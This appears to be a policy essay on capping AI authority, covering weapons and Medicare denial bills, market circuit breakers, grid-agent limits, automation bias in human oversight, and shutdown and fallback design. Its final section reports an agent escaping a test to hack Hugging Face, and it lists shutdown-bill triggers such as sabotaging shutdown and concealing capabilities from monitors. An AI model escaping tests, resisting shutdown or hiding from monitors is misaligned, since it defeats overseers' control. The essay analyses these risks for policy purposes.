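The word "appropriate" is the weak point because, as the Arms Control Association notes, it has lacked a clear definition. The Senate committee's draft tries to define it by requiring human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, a fail-safe that allows manual control, adequate monitoring data, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. A tester can check equipment for all of these, but a weapon could have every one and still leave an operator four seconds to think. A rival bill, S. 4113, has the same problem. It would prohibit autonomous lethal force without "appropriate human judgment and supervision", according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*.

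Moving the policy from a directive into a statute would still matter, because a defence secretary can rewrite a directive without Congress. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that a provision from Senator Mark Kelly would put the policy into statute. The draft assigns weapons checks to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department has asked to cut by two-thirds. The House bill takes a lighter approach, ordering updates to existing policy, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*.

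International rules are further off. On 21 November 2026 the countries in the UN convention on conventional weapons asked a group of government experts to write an instrument on autonomous weapons during 2027 and 2028, but put off deciding whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the convention works by consensus, so the United States and Russia were able to block treaty negotiations, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding text. The new mandate is still a step forward, because the group's previous task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The instrument will bind the United States only if the United States agrees to it.

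### Denials of medical care

The *Protecting Patients from Automated Denials Act*, H.R. 9734, would limit AI's authority over civilian decisions about health coverage in Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that many older Americans choose in place of the government's own Medicare coverage. These plans often require prior authorisation, which means the plan must agree to pay before treatment starts. Representatives Herb Conaway, a Democrat, and Greg Murphy, a Republican, introduced the bill on 16 July, and it went to two House committees (U.S. Congress, 2026).

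A qualified physician would have to review and approve any AI-assisted insurance denial, according to the Office of Congressman Herb Conaway's *Conaway and Murphy Introduce Bill to Protect Patients from AI-Assisted Insurance Denials* (2026). The physician would also have to sign a statement that the medical judgment was their own and that no AI had generated the denial or dictated it. Plans would have to tell patients when they had used AI, keep records for ten years and report to the health department every 90 days from 31 March 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Protecting Patients from Automated Denials Act*. The sponsors would have to change that date if they reintroduced the bill next year.

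The cap applies only to denials. A plan could let software approve a hip replacement in two seconds but would need a doctor to refuse one. That is sensible, because a mistaken refusal may leave a patient unable to walk, which is worse than an insurer losing money on a mistaken approval. Medicare rules already require a physician or another suitable professional to review a denial on medical grounds, so the bill mainly adds the signed statement, the disclosure and the audits. The wording of the statement could cause trouble, because it is unclear whether AI "generated" a denial if software drafts it and a doctor reads the whole file and agrees.

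A harder problem arises when people always follow the recommendation. In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. UnitedHealth has said that the tool does not make coverage decisions, which may be formally right, but an employee with a 1% target has almost no decision left to make. *AI-Generated Denials*, in the *Columbia Law Review*, discusses a Minnesota lawsuit that accuses the insurer of overriding doctors' judgments about necessary care. A U.S. congressional subcommittee found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose significantly while the company was automating its reviews, though the timing alone does not prove the software caused the rise.

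A cap could address this case by banning targets for agreement with the AI, and by treating the AI as the decision-maker wherever such targets exist. H.R. 9734 would at least let the health department inspect employee practices and the share of denials that plans later overturn. Even without a target, how much a doctor's review helps depends on how people behave when they supervise machines.

### How stock markets chose their numbers

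Automated trading provides the best example of operating envelopes, because regulators have imposed them there for decades and have had to revise the limits several times. The oldest are market-wide circuit breakers, which halt all US stock trading when an index falls by a set amount.

| In force from | Falls that halted trading | What prompted the numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 1988 | 250 and 400 points on the Dow Jones index | The crash of October 1987, when the Dow fell 22.6% in a day |
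| February 1997 | 350 and 550 points | Rising prices had made 250 points a small fall |
| April 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% of the Dow | The halts of October 1997, after a fall of about 7% |
| April 2013 | 7%, 13% and 20% of the S&P 500 index | The "flash crash" of May 2010, which fell just short of 10% |

The exchanges proposed these numbers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, approved them. The original limit of 250 points was about 12% of the Dow at first, but under 4% by early 1997. The exchanges raised the number but kept counting in points, so in October 1997 trading stopped after a fall of only about 4.5%, and many people thought the halt was unnecessary. Switching to percentages fixed that problem, but in May 2010 the Dow dropped about 9% in an afternoon and recovered most of the loss within minutes, without reaching the 10% limit.

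Staff of the SEC and the futures regulator investigated that crash and found that a fund had used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock index futures. The program limited its sales to 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute. But fast traders were passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster as prices fell. A limit tied to something the system itself can influence may loosen just when it should hold. The measure that worked was a five-second pause triggered by the futures exchange's own system, after which prices began to recover.

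A badly chosen threshold can do a lot of harm. In January 2016, China's regulator introduced trading halts for when the stock market fell 5% and 7%. After a 5% fall, traders rushed to sell before the market reached 7%, and on 7 January trading closed for the day after less than half an hour. The regulator suspended the scheme that evening, in its first week. The current American thresholds halted trading four times in March 2020, and the market reopened in an orderly way each time.

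Circuit breakers protect the whole market, while the SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, deals with a single firm whose software goes wrong. A broker with a direct connection to an exchange must have automatic controls that reject an order before it reaches the exchange if it would take the broker or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size looks like a mistake. The SEC was worried about brokers who let customers trade through their connections with no checks. The rule contains no dollar figures, so each broker sets "appropriate" limits based on its own capital and its customers' trading. The broker's chief executive certifies every year that the controls comply.

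Knight Capital, one of the largest stock traders in the country, was under this rule when it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The fault was in ordinary hand-written software that used no AI. According to the SEC's order of October 2013, a technician had copied new code to only seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers. The eighth still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that switched it on. That function no longer counted the shares it had bought or sold, so it kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of others.

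Knight had set a suitable limit of $2 million on the account that collected the unwanted trades. At the morning's average pace, the faulty server would have passed that limit in about a second, but nobody had connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Knight's other checks came before the router, so they missed the fault, which was in the router itself. Knight paid a $12 million penalty and survived only by selling most of the company to investors.

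### An envelope for the control room

The agent from the first section, which began by summarising alarms and ended up sending switching orders, could also have an envelope. There is no accident record for such agents on which to base the numbers, but grid engineers could borrow a limit from existing reliability standards. These require the organisations that balance supply and demand to hold enough reserve power to cover the largest single loss they expect, typically the sudden failure of their biggest generator. They must recover within 15 minutes and rebuild the reserve within another 90.

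Suppose the biggest generator supplies 1,000 megawatts and the utility holds that much in reserve. A regulator could let the agent connect or disconnect at most 100 megawatts in any 105 minutes, the full time it takes to recover from a loss and rebuild the reserve. The reserve would then be ten times the largest shortfall the agent could cause within its limit. But if the agent caused that shortfall while the generator was also down, the total would be 1,100 megawatts. To cover this, the utility could hold another 100 megawatts in reserve, which costs money, or suspend the agent whenever the reserve is already in use.

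Limiting how many megawatts the agent may switch is not enough, because where it acts matters as much as how much it switches. Opening one lightly loaded line can push its power onto neighbouring lines and overload them. Control rooms already run simulations that show whether the grid could survive the loss of one more line or generator. The same program could test each of the agent's orders and reject any that would leave a line overloaded, either at once or after one further failure. The program would need current data, which was missing on the day of the 2003 blackout. The regional coordinator's grid model was out of action for much of the afternoon, and the alarms at the Ohio utility where the trouble began had failed without its operators noticing, so an agent relying on those systems would not have detected the problem.

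Knight's case suggests putting the limit in a separate device between the agent and the breakers, with settings the agent has no permission to change. The SEC requires brokers to keep their controls under their own direct and exclusive control. Under an equivalent rule, the utility rather than the model's developer would control the device's settings.

Even a well-placed limit can fail if it applies to each action separately. In December 2015 attackers took over operators' computers at three Ukrainian power companies and cut off about 225,000 customers by opening breakers at dozens of substations. Opening a breaker is a routine command, and a rule of "no more than 10 megawatts per order" would have let an attacker, or a confused agent, cut off 300 megawatts with thirty orders. Bank customers used to split large cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 that triggers a report to the government,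 so Congress made the splitting a crime. That approach depends on proving intent, which is hard to do with software. A limit on the running total is simpler, provided it covers every agent the utility uses. Ten agents with 100 megawatts each could otherwise cut off as much power as the biggest generator supplies. Neighbouring utilities that use the same model would also need a shared total, since one bad update could make all their agents fail together.

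### What the limits cost

Any of these limits may prevent AI from doing something better than people would. Raza, Gerke and colleagues (2026) note in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* that automated review could get patients treated sooner, though they also report concern about wrongful denials. The 2003 blackout is a more awkward example for supporters of tight limits. The official investigation concluded that cutting off customers using 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron in time could have prevented the wider collapse. Human operators did not do this, and an AI agent with a 100-megawatt limit could not have.

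In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, made the same argument about nuclear weapons. They argued that faster missiles leave a president too little time to respond, and that the United States should consider an automated system that could order retaliation. The argument is weak because American missile submarines are built to survive a first strike, so a president doesn't have to launch within minutes to be able to retaliate. The country would therefore lose very little by banning automated launch, which would save time it doesn't need and risk a mistaken launch that couldn't be undone.

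The reply has to be different for the grid, because refusing to act can also black out a city. Engineers can assign the rare, drastic action to a simple automatic device with a fixed trigger, as many utilities do with relays that disconnect customers when voltage or frequency drops too far. The agent can still recommend a 1,500-megawatt cut to an operator. The F-16 fighter has an automatic system that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and the US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had passed out. Those pilots would have died if the system had required their approval. But its operating envelope is very narrow. It acts only in the last moments before a crash, only rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, and then returns control to the pilot.

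A harder part of the objection is that a limit can prevent utilities from gathering evidence that it is too strict. If no agent ever switches more than 100 megawatts, nobody learns whether one could handle 500 safely. Utilities could partly answer this by having the agent record what it would have done on each shift, then comparing its choices with the operators'. That comparison would not show how the grid would have responded to the agent's orders, so any increase in the limit would still have to come in small steps.

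## Human oversight as a requirement

A cap on an AI's authority relies on the person with the final say to notice when the AI is wrong. Many other rules for high-stakes systems also rely on this, and lawmakers tend to write them as a demand for "human oversight". The phrase covers four different duties, and an organisation can carry out one while neglecting the rest.

The strictest form of oversight is approval before action, where the system cannot act until a person agrees. Engineers call this a human in the loop, and H.R. 9734 would require it for AI-assisted denials of care. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as an operator does with a ship's automatic missile defences. Review on appeal comes later, when someone harmed by a decision asks a person to reconsider it. General accountability means a named official answers for the system's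 overall performance without reviewing each case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar role, "over the loop", in which a person sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance.

Vought's memorandum on federal AI combines "human oversight, intervention, and accountability" in a single requirement and lets agencies decide what is suitable. It acknowledges in a footnote that nobody can approve each use of a safety mechanism that has to act immediately. But a hospital bound by the same wording could claim to have oversight by naming a vice-president who reads a quarterly report.

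Whoever does one of these jobs needs time, information, competence and authority. What counts as enough depends on the job.

| Duty | Time | Information | Competence | Authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval | Long enough on each case to form an independent view | The full file, not only the AI's summary | Able to do the task without the AI | To refuse without a penalty or a quota |
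| Supervision | A warning while action can still help | A live view of what the system is doing and about to do | Practice at taking over in an emergency | Working controls, and permission to use them on suspicion |
| Appeal | A ruling before the harm becomes permanent | What the AI relied on, plus new evidence from the person affected | Knowledge of the rules for that kind of case | To reverse the decision |
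| Accountability | Regular hours for the job | Error rates, complaints and counts of overrides | Enough statistics to spot a problem | To suspend the system |

Appeals are also weak because someone has to request them. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, points out that many people lack the means or knowledge to request a review, and that a slow review may finish after the harm is done. A low number of appeals is therefore poor evidence that the decisions were right. Green also cites research showing that automation can erode people's skills. An operator who has only approved switching orders for five years may no longer be able to write one.

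### The argument for requiring it

The usual case for human oversight rests on four premises:

1. The AI will sometimes recommend or do something harmful.
2. A competent person with the right information could tell that it was wrong.
3. In ordinary work that person does notice, and doesn't reject too many sound outputs along the way.
4. The person can then stop or correct the action in time.

If all four premises hold, the system does less harm with a person overseeing it than without one. Hardly anyone disputes that AI makes harmful mistakes. Whether a person could recognise a mistake depends on the task. A grid operator can see that an order names the wrong breaker, but nobody can tell just by looking that a prediction of a patient's return to hospital within a month is false. Whether there is time to act depends largely on engineering. The third premise is about how people behave, and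 Green found that policymakers rarely cite evidence for it.

Some people also want oversight because they believe a human should answer for a decision that ruins someone's life. That can be right even if the human never catches an error, but it supports appeals and accountability more than it supports having someone approve every case.

### How often people catch the errors

People tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias and first described it in aviation. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* takes its clearest experimental estimate for medicine from Dratsch and colleagues (2023), who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists also saw a suggested rating for each image, which they believed came from a new AI product but which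 the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare good advice with bad advice, not with no advice, so part of the drop may reflect the radiologists' loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. Another experiment suggests that bad advice does cause harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, also a review, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy well below the baseline.

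Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study in which nine readers rated 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, the inexperienced readers' "unremarkable" ratings fell from 19 out of 30 without AI to 7 with it. The very experienced readers gave 19 both times. With only 30 readings per group, the study is too small to show that experts are immune to automation bias, and the mammogram results suggest they are not.

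Training and warnings don't reliably stop people from following wrong AI advice. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose ChatGPT advice contained planted errors scored significantly lower than those who got error-free advice. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays have followed wrong AI advice even after researchers warned them that the system was unreliable.

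People may accept an AI's errors partly because disagreeing is more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check carbon dioxide figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants accepted more errors when they had to correct a wrong figure as well as flag it. Bonus pay made no consistent difference, but people who were sceptical of AI caught more mistakes. The participants were online workers with nothing serious at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a hospital. But many workplaces also make disagreeing more work, by requiring one click to accept a recommendation and a written justification to override it.

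The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments dating from January 2020 to June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

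How well people and AI did together depended heavily on which was better at the task. In one set of experiments, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. On photographs of birds, people scored 81%, an AI also scored 73%, and the two together scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Explanations and confidence scores, which many oversight policies rely on, made no significant difference.

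AI has improved a lot since June 2023, so more tasks now probably resemble the hotel reviews than the birds. A law that gives a person the final decision on those tasks could make the average decision worse. But a control room operator who rejects a few good switching orders may still be worth having if they also stop the one that would black out a city. These experiments did not measure how well people catch such errors.

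### The test driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's safeguard was a human on the loop, an operator in the driver's seat who was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published the official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other", and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's lane. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second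 before braking at that point, because the company was worried about false alarms and expected the operator to step in. The car did not alert the operator during that second. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a video on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, so the crash was probably avoidable.

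Still, Uber had given her a job that few people can do well for long. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. The investigators wrote that "humans are very poor at this task" of monitoring automation for failures, and they cited research showing that people get worse at it when failures are rare. Five months before the collision, Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. It had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during self-driving, partly because the radars might interfere with each other. That braking avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 variations Volvo simulated.

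*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls the design of the overseer's job an overlooked part of AI oversight. Uber redesigned its operators' job after the crash. It put a second person back in the car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

Fortune (2019) reported that in March 2019 a prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but recommended that police investigate Vasquez further. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023).

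### Whether oversight rules excuse bad systems

Green argues that oversight rules let vendors and agencies shift the blame for a faulty algorithm onto the low-level employee assigned to supervise it. Of the 41 policies on government algorithms that he surveyed, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, a restriction that an agency can avoid by having someone click "approve". Another 14 stress that the employee can overrule the algorithm. American judges can overrule risk scores for defendants awaiting trial, and Green cites evidence that they often do so to detain people whom the algorithm recommended releasing. The other seven policies require "meaningful" human input, but none defines it precisely.

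Green's more serious charge is that rules requiring human oversight make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency that would otherwise have to defend its algorithm's error rate can point to the caseworker who makes the final decision. The federal personnel office's advice on hiring tools relies on similar reasoning. Green instead proposes "institutional oversight," under which an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show evidence that its human overseers improve the results. It could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved that justification.

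There are good objections to the claim that people can't oversee algorithms. Green himself mentions Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues found gains where people were better than the AI. Beck and colleagues' results suggest employers can improve oversight by choosing more sceptical reviewers and making corrections easier.

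Better displays may also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 72 physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the cases, the advice contained serious planted errors. Some physicians also saw a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on standard tests and a traffic-light rating of each piece of advice. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the advice alone, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the improvement could be quite small. The ratings came from three other AI models, which could rate bad advice green if they made the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

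These replies weaken Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms well, but not his claim that oversight requirements provide an excuse for using flawed ones. A hospital that never measures how many errors its reviewers catch gets the same legal credit for having them whether they catch 90% or none. The remedy is to give no credit for reviewers whose performance hasn't been measured, which is also part of Green's proposal.

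### How many errors get through

Suppose a reviewer approves or rejects 400 AI recommendations a shift, and 1% of them are wrong. If the reviewer catches 60% of those four errors, the organisation acts on an average of 1.6 wrong recommendations a shift, or 400 a year over 250 shifts. In general, the number of errors that get through is the number of recommendations, times the AI's error rate, times the share of errors the reviewer misses.

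| Recommendations per shift | Time for each in an eight-hour shift | Errors acted on if the reviewer catches 30% | 60% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 144 seconds | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 400 | 72 seconds | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 800 | 36 seconds | 5.6 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

The catch rate probably falls as the workload rises. If a reviewer with 800 recommendations catches only 30% of the errors, 5.6 get through, three and a half times as many as before. Hiring a second reviewer and giving each of them 200 recommendations helps only if the extra time makes them more accurate. At a catch rate of 60%, each would miss 0.8 errors and the total would still be 1.6. At 80%, the total would fall to 0.8.

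Reviewers also reject sound recommendations. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 1% of the 396 sound recommendations in the original shift adds about four errors while catching only 2.4. Review reduces the total number of errors only if the rate of wrong rejections stays below about 0.6%. A higher rate may be acceptable where a wrong rejection does little harm, such as briefly delaying routine maintenance, but not where it denies someone treatment.

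Now suppose the AI improves until only 0.1% of its recommendations are wrong, or 0.4 a shift. The reviewer sees so few errors that the catch rate drops to 20%. Only 0.32 errors a shift get through, so the public is much safer than before. But the reviewer now catches only about one error every 12 or 13 shifts, and wrongly rejecting one sound recommendation in 5,000 would cancel out that benefit. The organisation would do better to have the reviewer study a sample of cases closely than approve all 400.

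### What a testable rule would say

A rule that an inspector could check would name a duty and set a measure for it. For the duty of approving recommendations, the obvious measure is the share of planted errors that the reviewer rejects. The organisation mixes recommendations it knows are wrong with real ones, records whether the reviewer rejects them, and cancels any wrongly approved ones before they take effect. Airports already test screeners in a similar way, by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags.

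*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 breast-imaging study, counts a response as automation bias when a trainee's answer matches the AI's wrong suggestion instead of the correct answer. A regulator could use the same test to separate reviewers who follow the AI's wrong suggestions from those who make their own mistakes, since the two need different remedies.

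Small tests would give only a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could be from about 40% to 80%. If they catch 60 of 100, it is probably between 50% and 70%. At four planted errors a shift, reaching 100 would take 25 shifts and about five minutes of the reviewer's time per shift. The planted errors have to resemble the AI's real mistakes, so someone other than the vendor should write them. They would also double the share of wrong recommendations from 1% to 2%, which may keep reviewers more alert. That would improve safety, but the measured catch rate might not last if the planting stopped. Inspectors would also need to know how often reviewers reject correct recommendations, because a reviewer could catch every planted error by rejecting everything.

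The same tests can set a workload cap. Radiologists and grid operators would need different caps, so a sector regulator could require each organisation to find the highest workload at which its reviewers still meet the required catch rate, and to stay below it. Uber's four-hour limit is a cruder cap that needs no testing. The rule could also require that rejecting a recommendation take no more effort than accepting it.

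Human supervisors need a minimum amount of time to respond. The organisation would run unannounced drills and record how long trained operators take to notice an alert, understand it and act. If 95% of them do this within eight seconds, the system must alert them at least eight seconds before the last moment when action can help. Uber's car gave its operator 0.2 seconds of warning. A system that cannot give enough warning needs an automatic safeguard, and its maker should not count human supervision as a safety measure.

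To estimate how many mistakes the appeals process misses, a regulator could have independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of unchallenged decisions. An accountable official would have to receive all these results and have the power to suspend the system.

Organisations would need to repeat the tests whenever the AI changes. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. If reviewers fall below the required catch rate after an update, the organisation could cut their workload, go back to the earlier version or stop using the AI for that task. Until the reviewers pass again, the organisation could not count them as a safeguard when arguing that the system is safe.

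## Shutdown, fallback and safe failure

When reviewers or supervisors find that an AI has become unsafe, stopping it requires a technical means, such as revoking a password or pulling a cable, and the legal authority to order the stop, which comes from a statute, a contract or ownership. A fallback, which may be a manual procedure, a simpler controller or an earlier version of the system, then has to take over the AI's work. Politicians tend to conflate all three under the term "kill switch".

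The ability to stop a model, the authority to order a shutdown and the knowledge of who depends on the model may belong to different organisations. A utility can disconnect an AI agent in its control room from its own breakers, but it cannot stop the same model from running at other utilities. The model's developer can stop it everywhere but may not know which customers have operators ready to take over. A federal official with the power to order a shutdown may know even less about who depends on the model.

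### When stopping is safe

Engineers call a system fail-safe if it reaches a harmless state when something goes wrong. On a train with air brakes, for example, a burst hose lowers the air pressure, which applies the brakes. A fail-operational system is designed to keep working after a fault because stopping would be dangerous. The right design depends on what the system does and how soon someone would be hurt if it stopped.

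| System | If the AI simply stops | Time before harm | Suitable design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot for general questions | Users see an error message | Usually no harm | Fail-safe: switch it off |
| Hospital tool that flags urgent head scans | Scans wait in order of arrival | Minutes to hours | Fail-safe, with a clear warning to staff |
| Grid voltage controller | The transformer stays at its last setting | Minutes to hours, depending on demand | A simple controller takes over |
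| Aircraft flight controls | Pilots may lose control | Seconds | Fail-operational |

The hospital tool is fail-safe only if staff notice that it has stopped. Suppose 40 scans are waiting, each takes three minutes to read, and the last one shows a bleed. The tool would have moved that scan to the front, but without it the patient waits almost two hours. Radiologists who know the tool is down can ask the emergency department which patients look worst, but if it stops flagging scans without warning, they may assume that none is urgent.

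Keeping the voltage controller's last setting may be harmless at 3 a.m. but not at 5 p.m., when demand rises and the voltage drops. As a fallback, the utility can keep an ordinary regulator connected to adjust the transformer whenever the voltage stays outside a fixed range for, say, 30 seconds. Utilities used such regulators for decades before neural networks.

The control-room agent is harder to stop safely because its work takes several steps. Someone might stop it after it has disconnected a neighbourhood from one power line but before it has connected the neighbourhood to another. That would leave the neighbourhood without power, and the operator may not know which step the agent had reached. A better off-switch would block new tasks at once, show the operator the state of every breaker involved, and let the operator finish or reverse the interrupted task.

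Aircraft designers get fail-operational behaviour from redundancy. Some airliners can land themselves in fog too thick for the pilots to take over in the last seconds, so the autopilot must be able to finish the landing after a fault. If it has three channels, two working ones can outvote a faulty one. If each channel fails independently once in 10,000 hours, the chance of losing at least two in the same hour is about 3 × (1/10,000)², or one in 33 million. But if 1% of faults affect all three channels at once, the chance of losing all three in the same hour is one in a million, about 33 times higher.

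Copies of one neural network are particularly likely to fail together, because they learned from the same data and will misread the same unusual input. Even conventional software has this problem. In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. Its main and backup guidance units ran the same software, and the same arithmetic error shut both down within a tenth of a second of each other.

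A human fallback can fail too. In June 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected as its designers intended. The crew had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. They stalled the aircraft, and it hit the sea less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. In 2013 the FAA urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often.

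### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main shutdown proposal in Congress is H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act. Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. If it does not, he can reintroduce the bill in January as a member of the new majority's leadership.

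The bill covers only companies that pass the cost and revenue thresholds described earlier and offer their technology to others. The U.S. House text specifies that they offer it through an online service or something similar, and exempts companies whose technology is only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. A utility that buys access for its own control room would therefore have no duties under the bill. A developer that only publishes a model's weights (its parameters) for download would probably have none either, and could not shut down the copies on other people's computers.

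Within 90 days of enactment, the Homeland Security secretary, acting through CISA, would have to require covered companies to maintain the ability to:

1. stop inference, meaning that the model no longer produces output;
2. end users' access;
3. suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the company or the secretary identifies as a risk; and
4. shut the technology down.

The secretary must also consider requiring graduated responses, including slowing the model down, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it, shutting it down, and moving operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the ability to slow a model down as a requirement for developers, but the bill only lists it among the measures to consider. The same is true of the backup system, so CISA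 could write its rules without requiring any fallback.

The secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but only when writing the rules. An emergency order needs only to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The secretary could meet that test without finding out which hospitals and utilities use the model.

### What would trigger an order

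Before issuing an emergency order, the secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- The AI does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the AI down.
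- The AI conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without permission, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

Only the trigger based on deaths or damage requires actual harm. The others would let the government act early, when a shutdown does the most good, but they could also cover trivial events. Suppose an operator tells the control-room agent to leave a line alone, and the agent misreads the line's number and opens it. The agent has disobeyed an instruction in critical infrastructure. The secretary would have to decide whether it was pursuing a goal nobody intended or had just made a mistake, and could stop the model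 for every customer based on that judgment.

The bill exempts anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Some exemption is sensible, because a company might otherwise avoid looking for dangerous behaviour for fear of finding it. But the Hugging Face breach began during an internal OpenAI evaluation and involved an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast points out, so the bill might not cover the incident that prompted it. The secretary could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agent had escaped. OpenAI could respond that the evaluation was "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. Congress could resolve this by ending the exemption as soon as a test affects someone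 else's computers.

After receiving an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as is practical, and confirm that it has complied. It has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force during the reconsideration. The secretary then has five days to decide, and a request not answered by then counts as refused. The company also has 60 days from the date of the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

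The order has no expiry date, and the bill gives only the developer a right to appeal. A hospital that lost a tool it relied on would depend on the developer to use that right.

Civil penalties go up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company with the bill's minimum of $500 million in covered revenue could owe a year of that revenue for violating the emergency provisions for 25 days. The bill excuses minor violations and technical defects that the company corrects within 30 days.

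### The Senate's attempt

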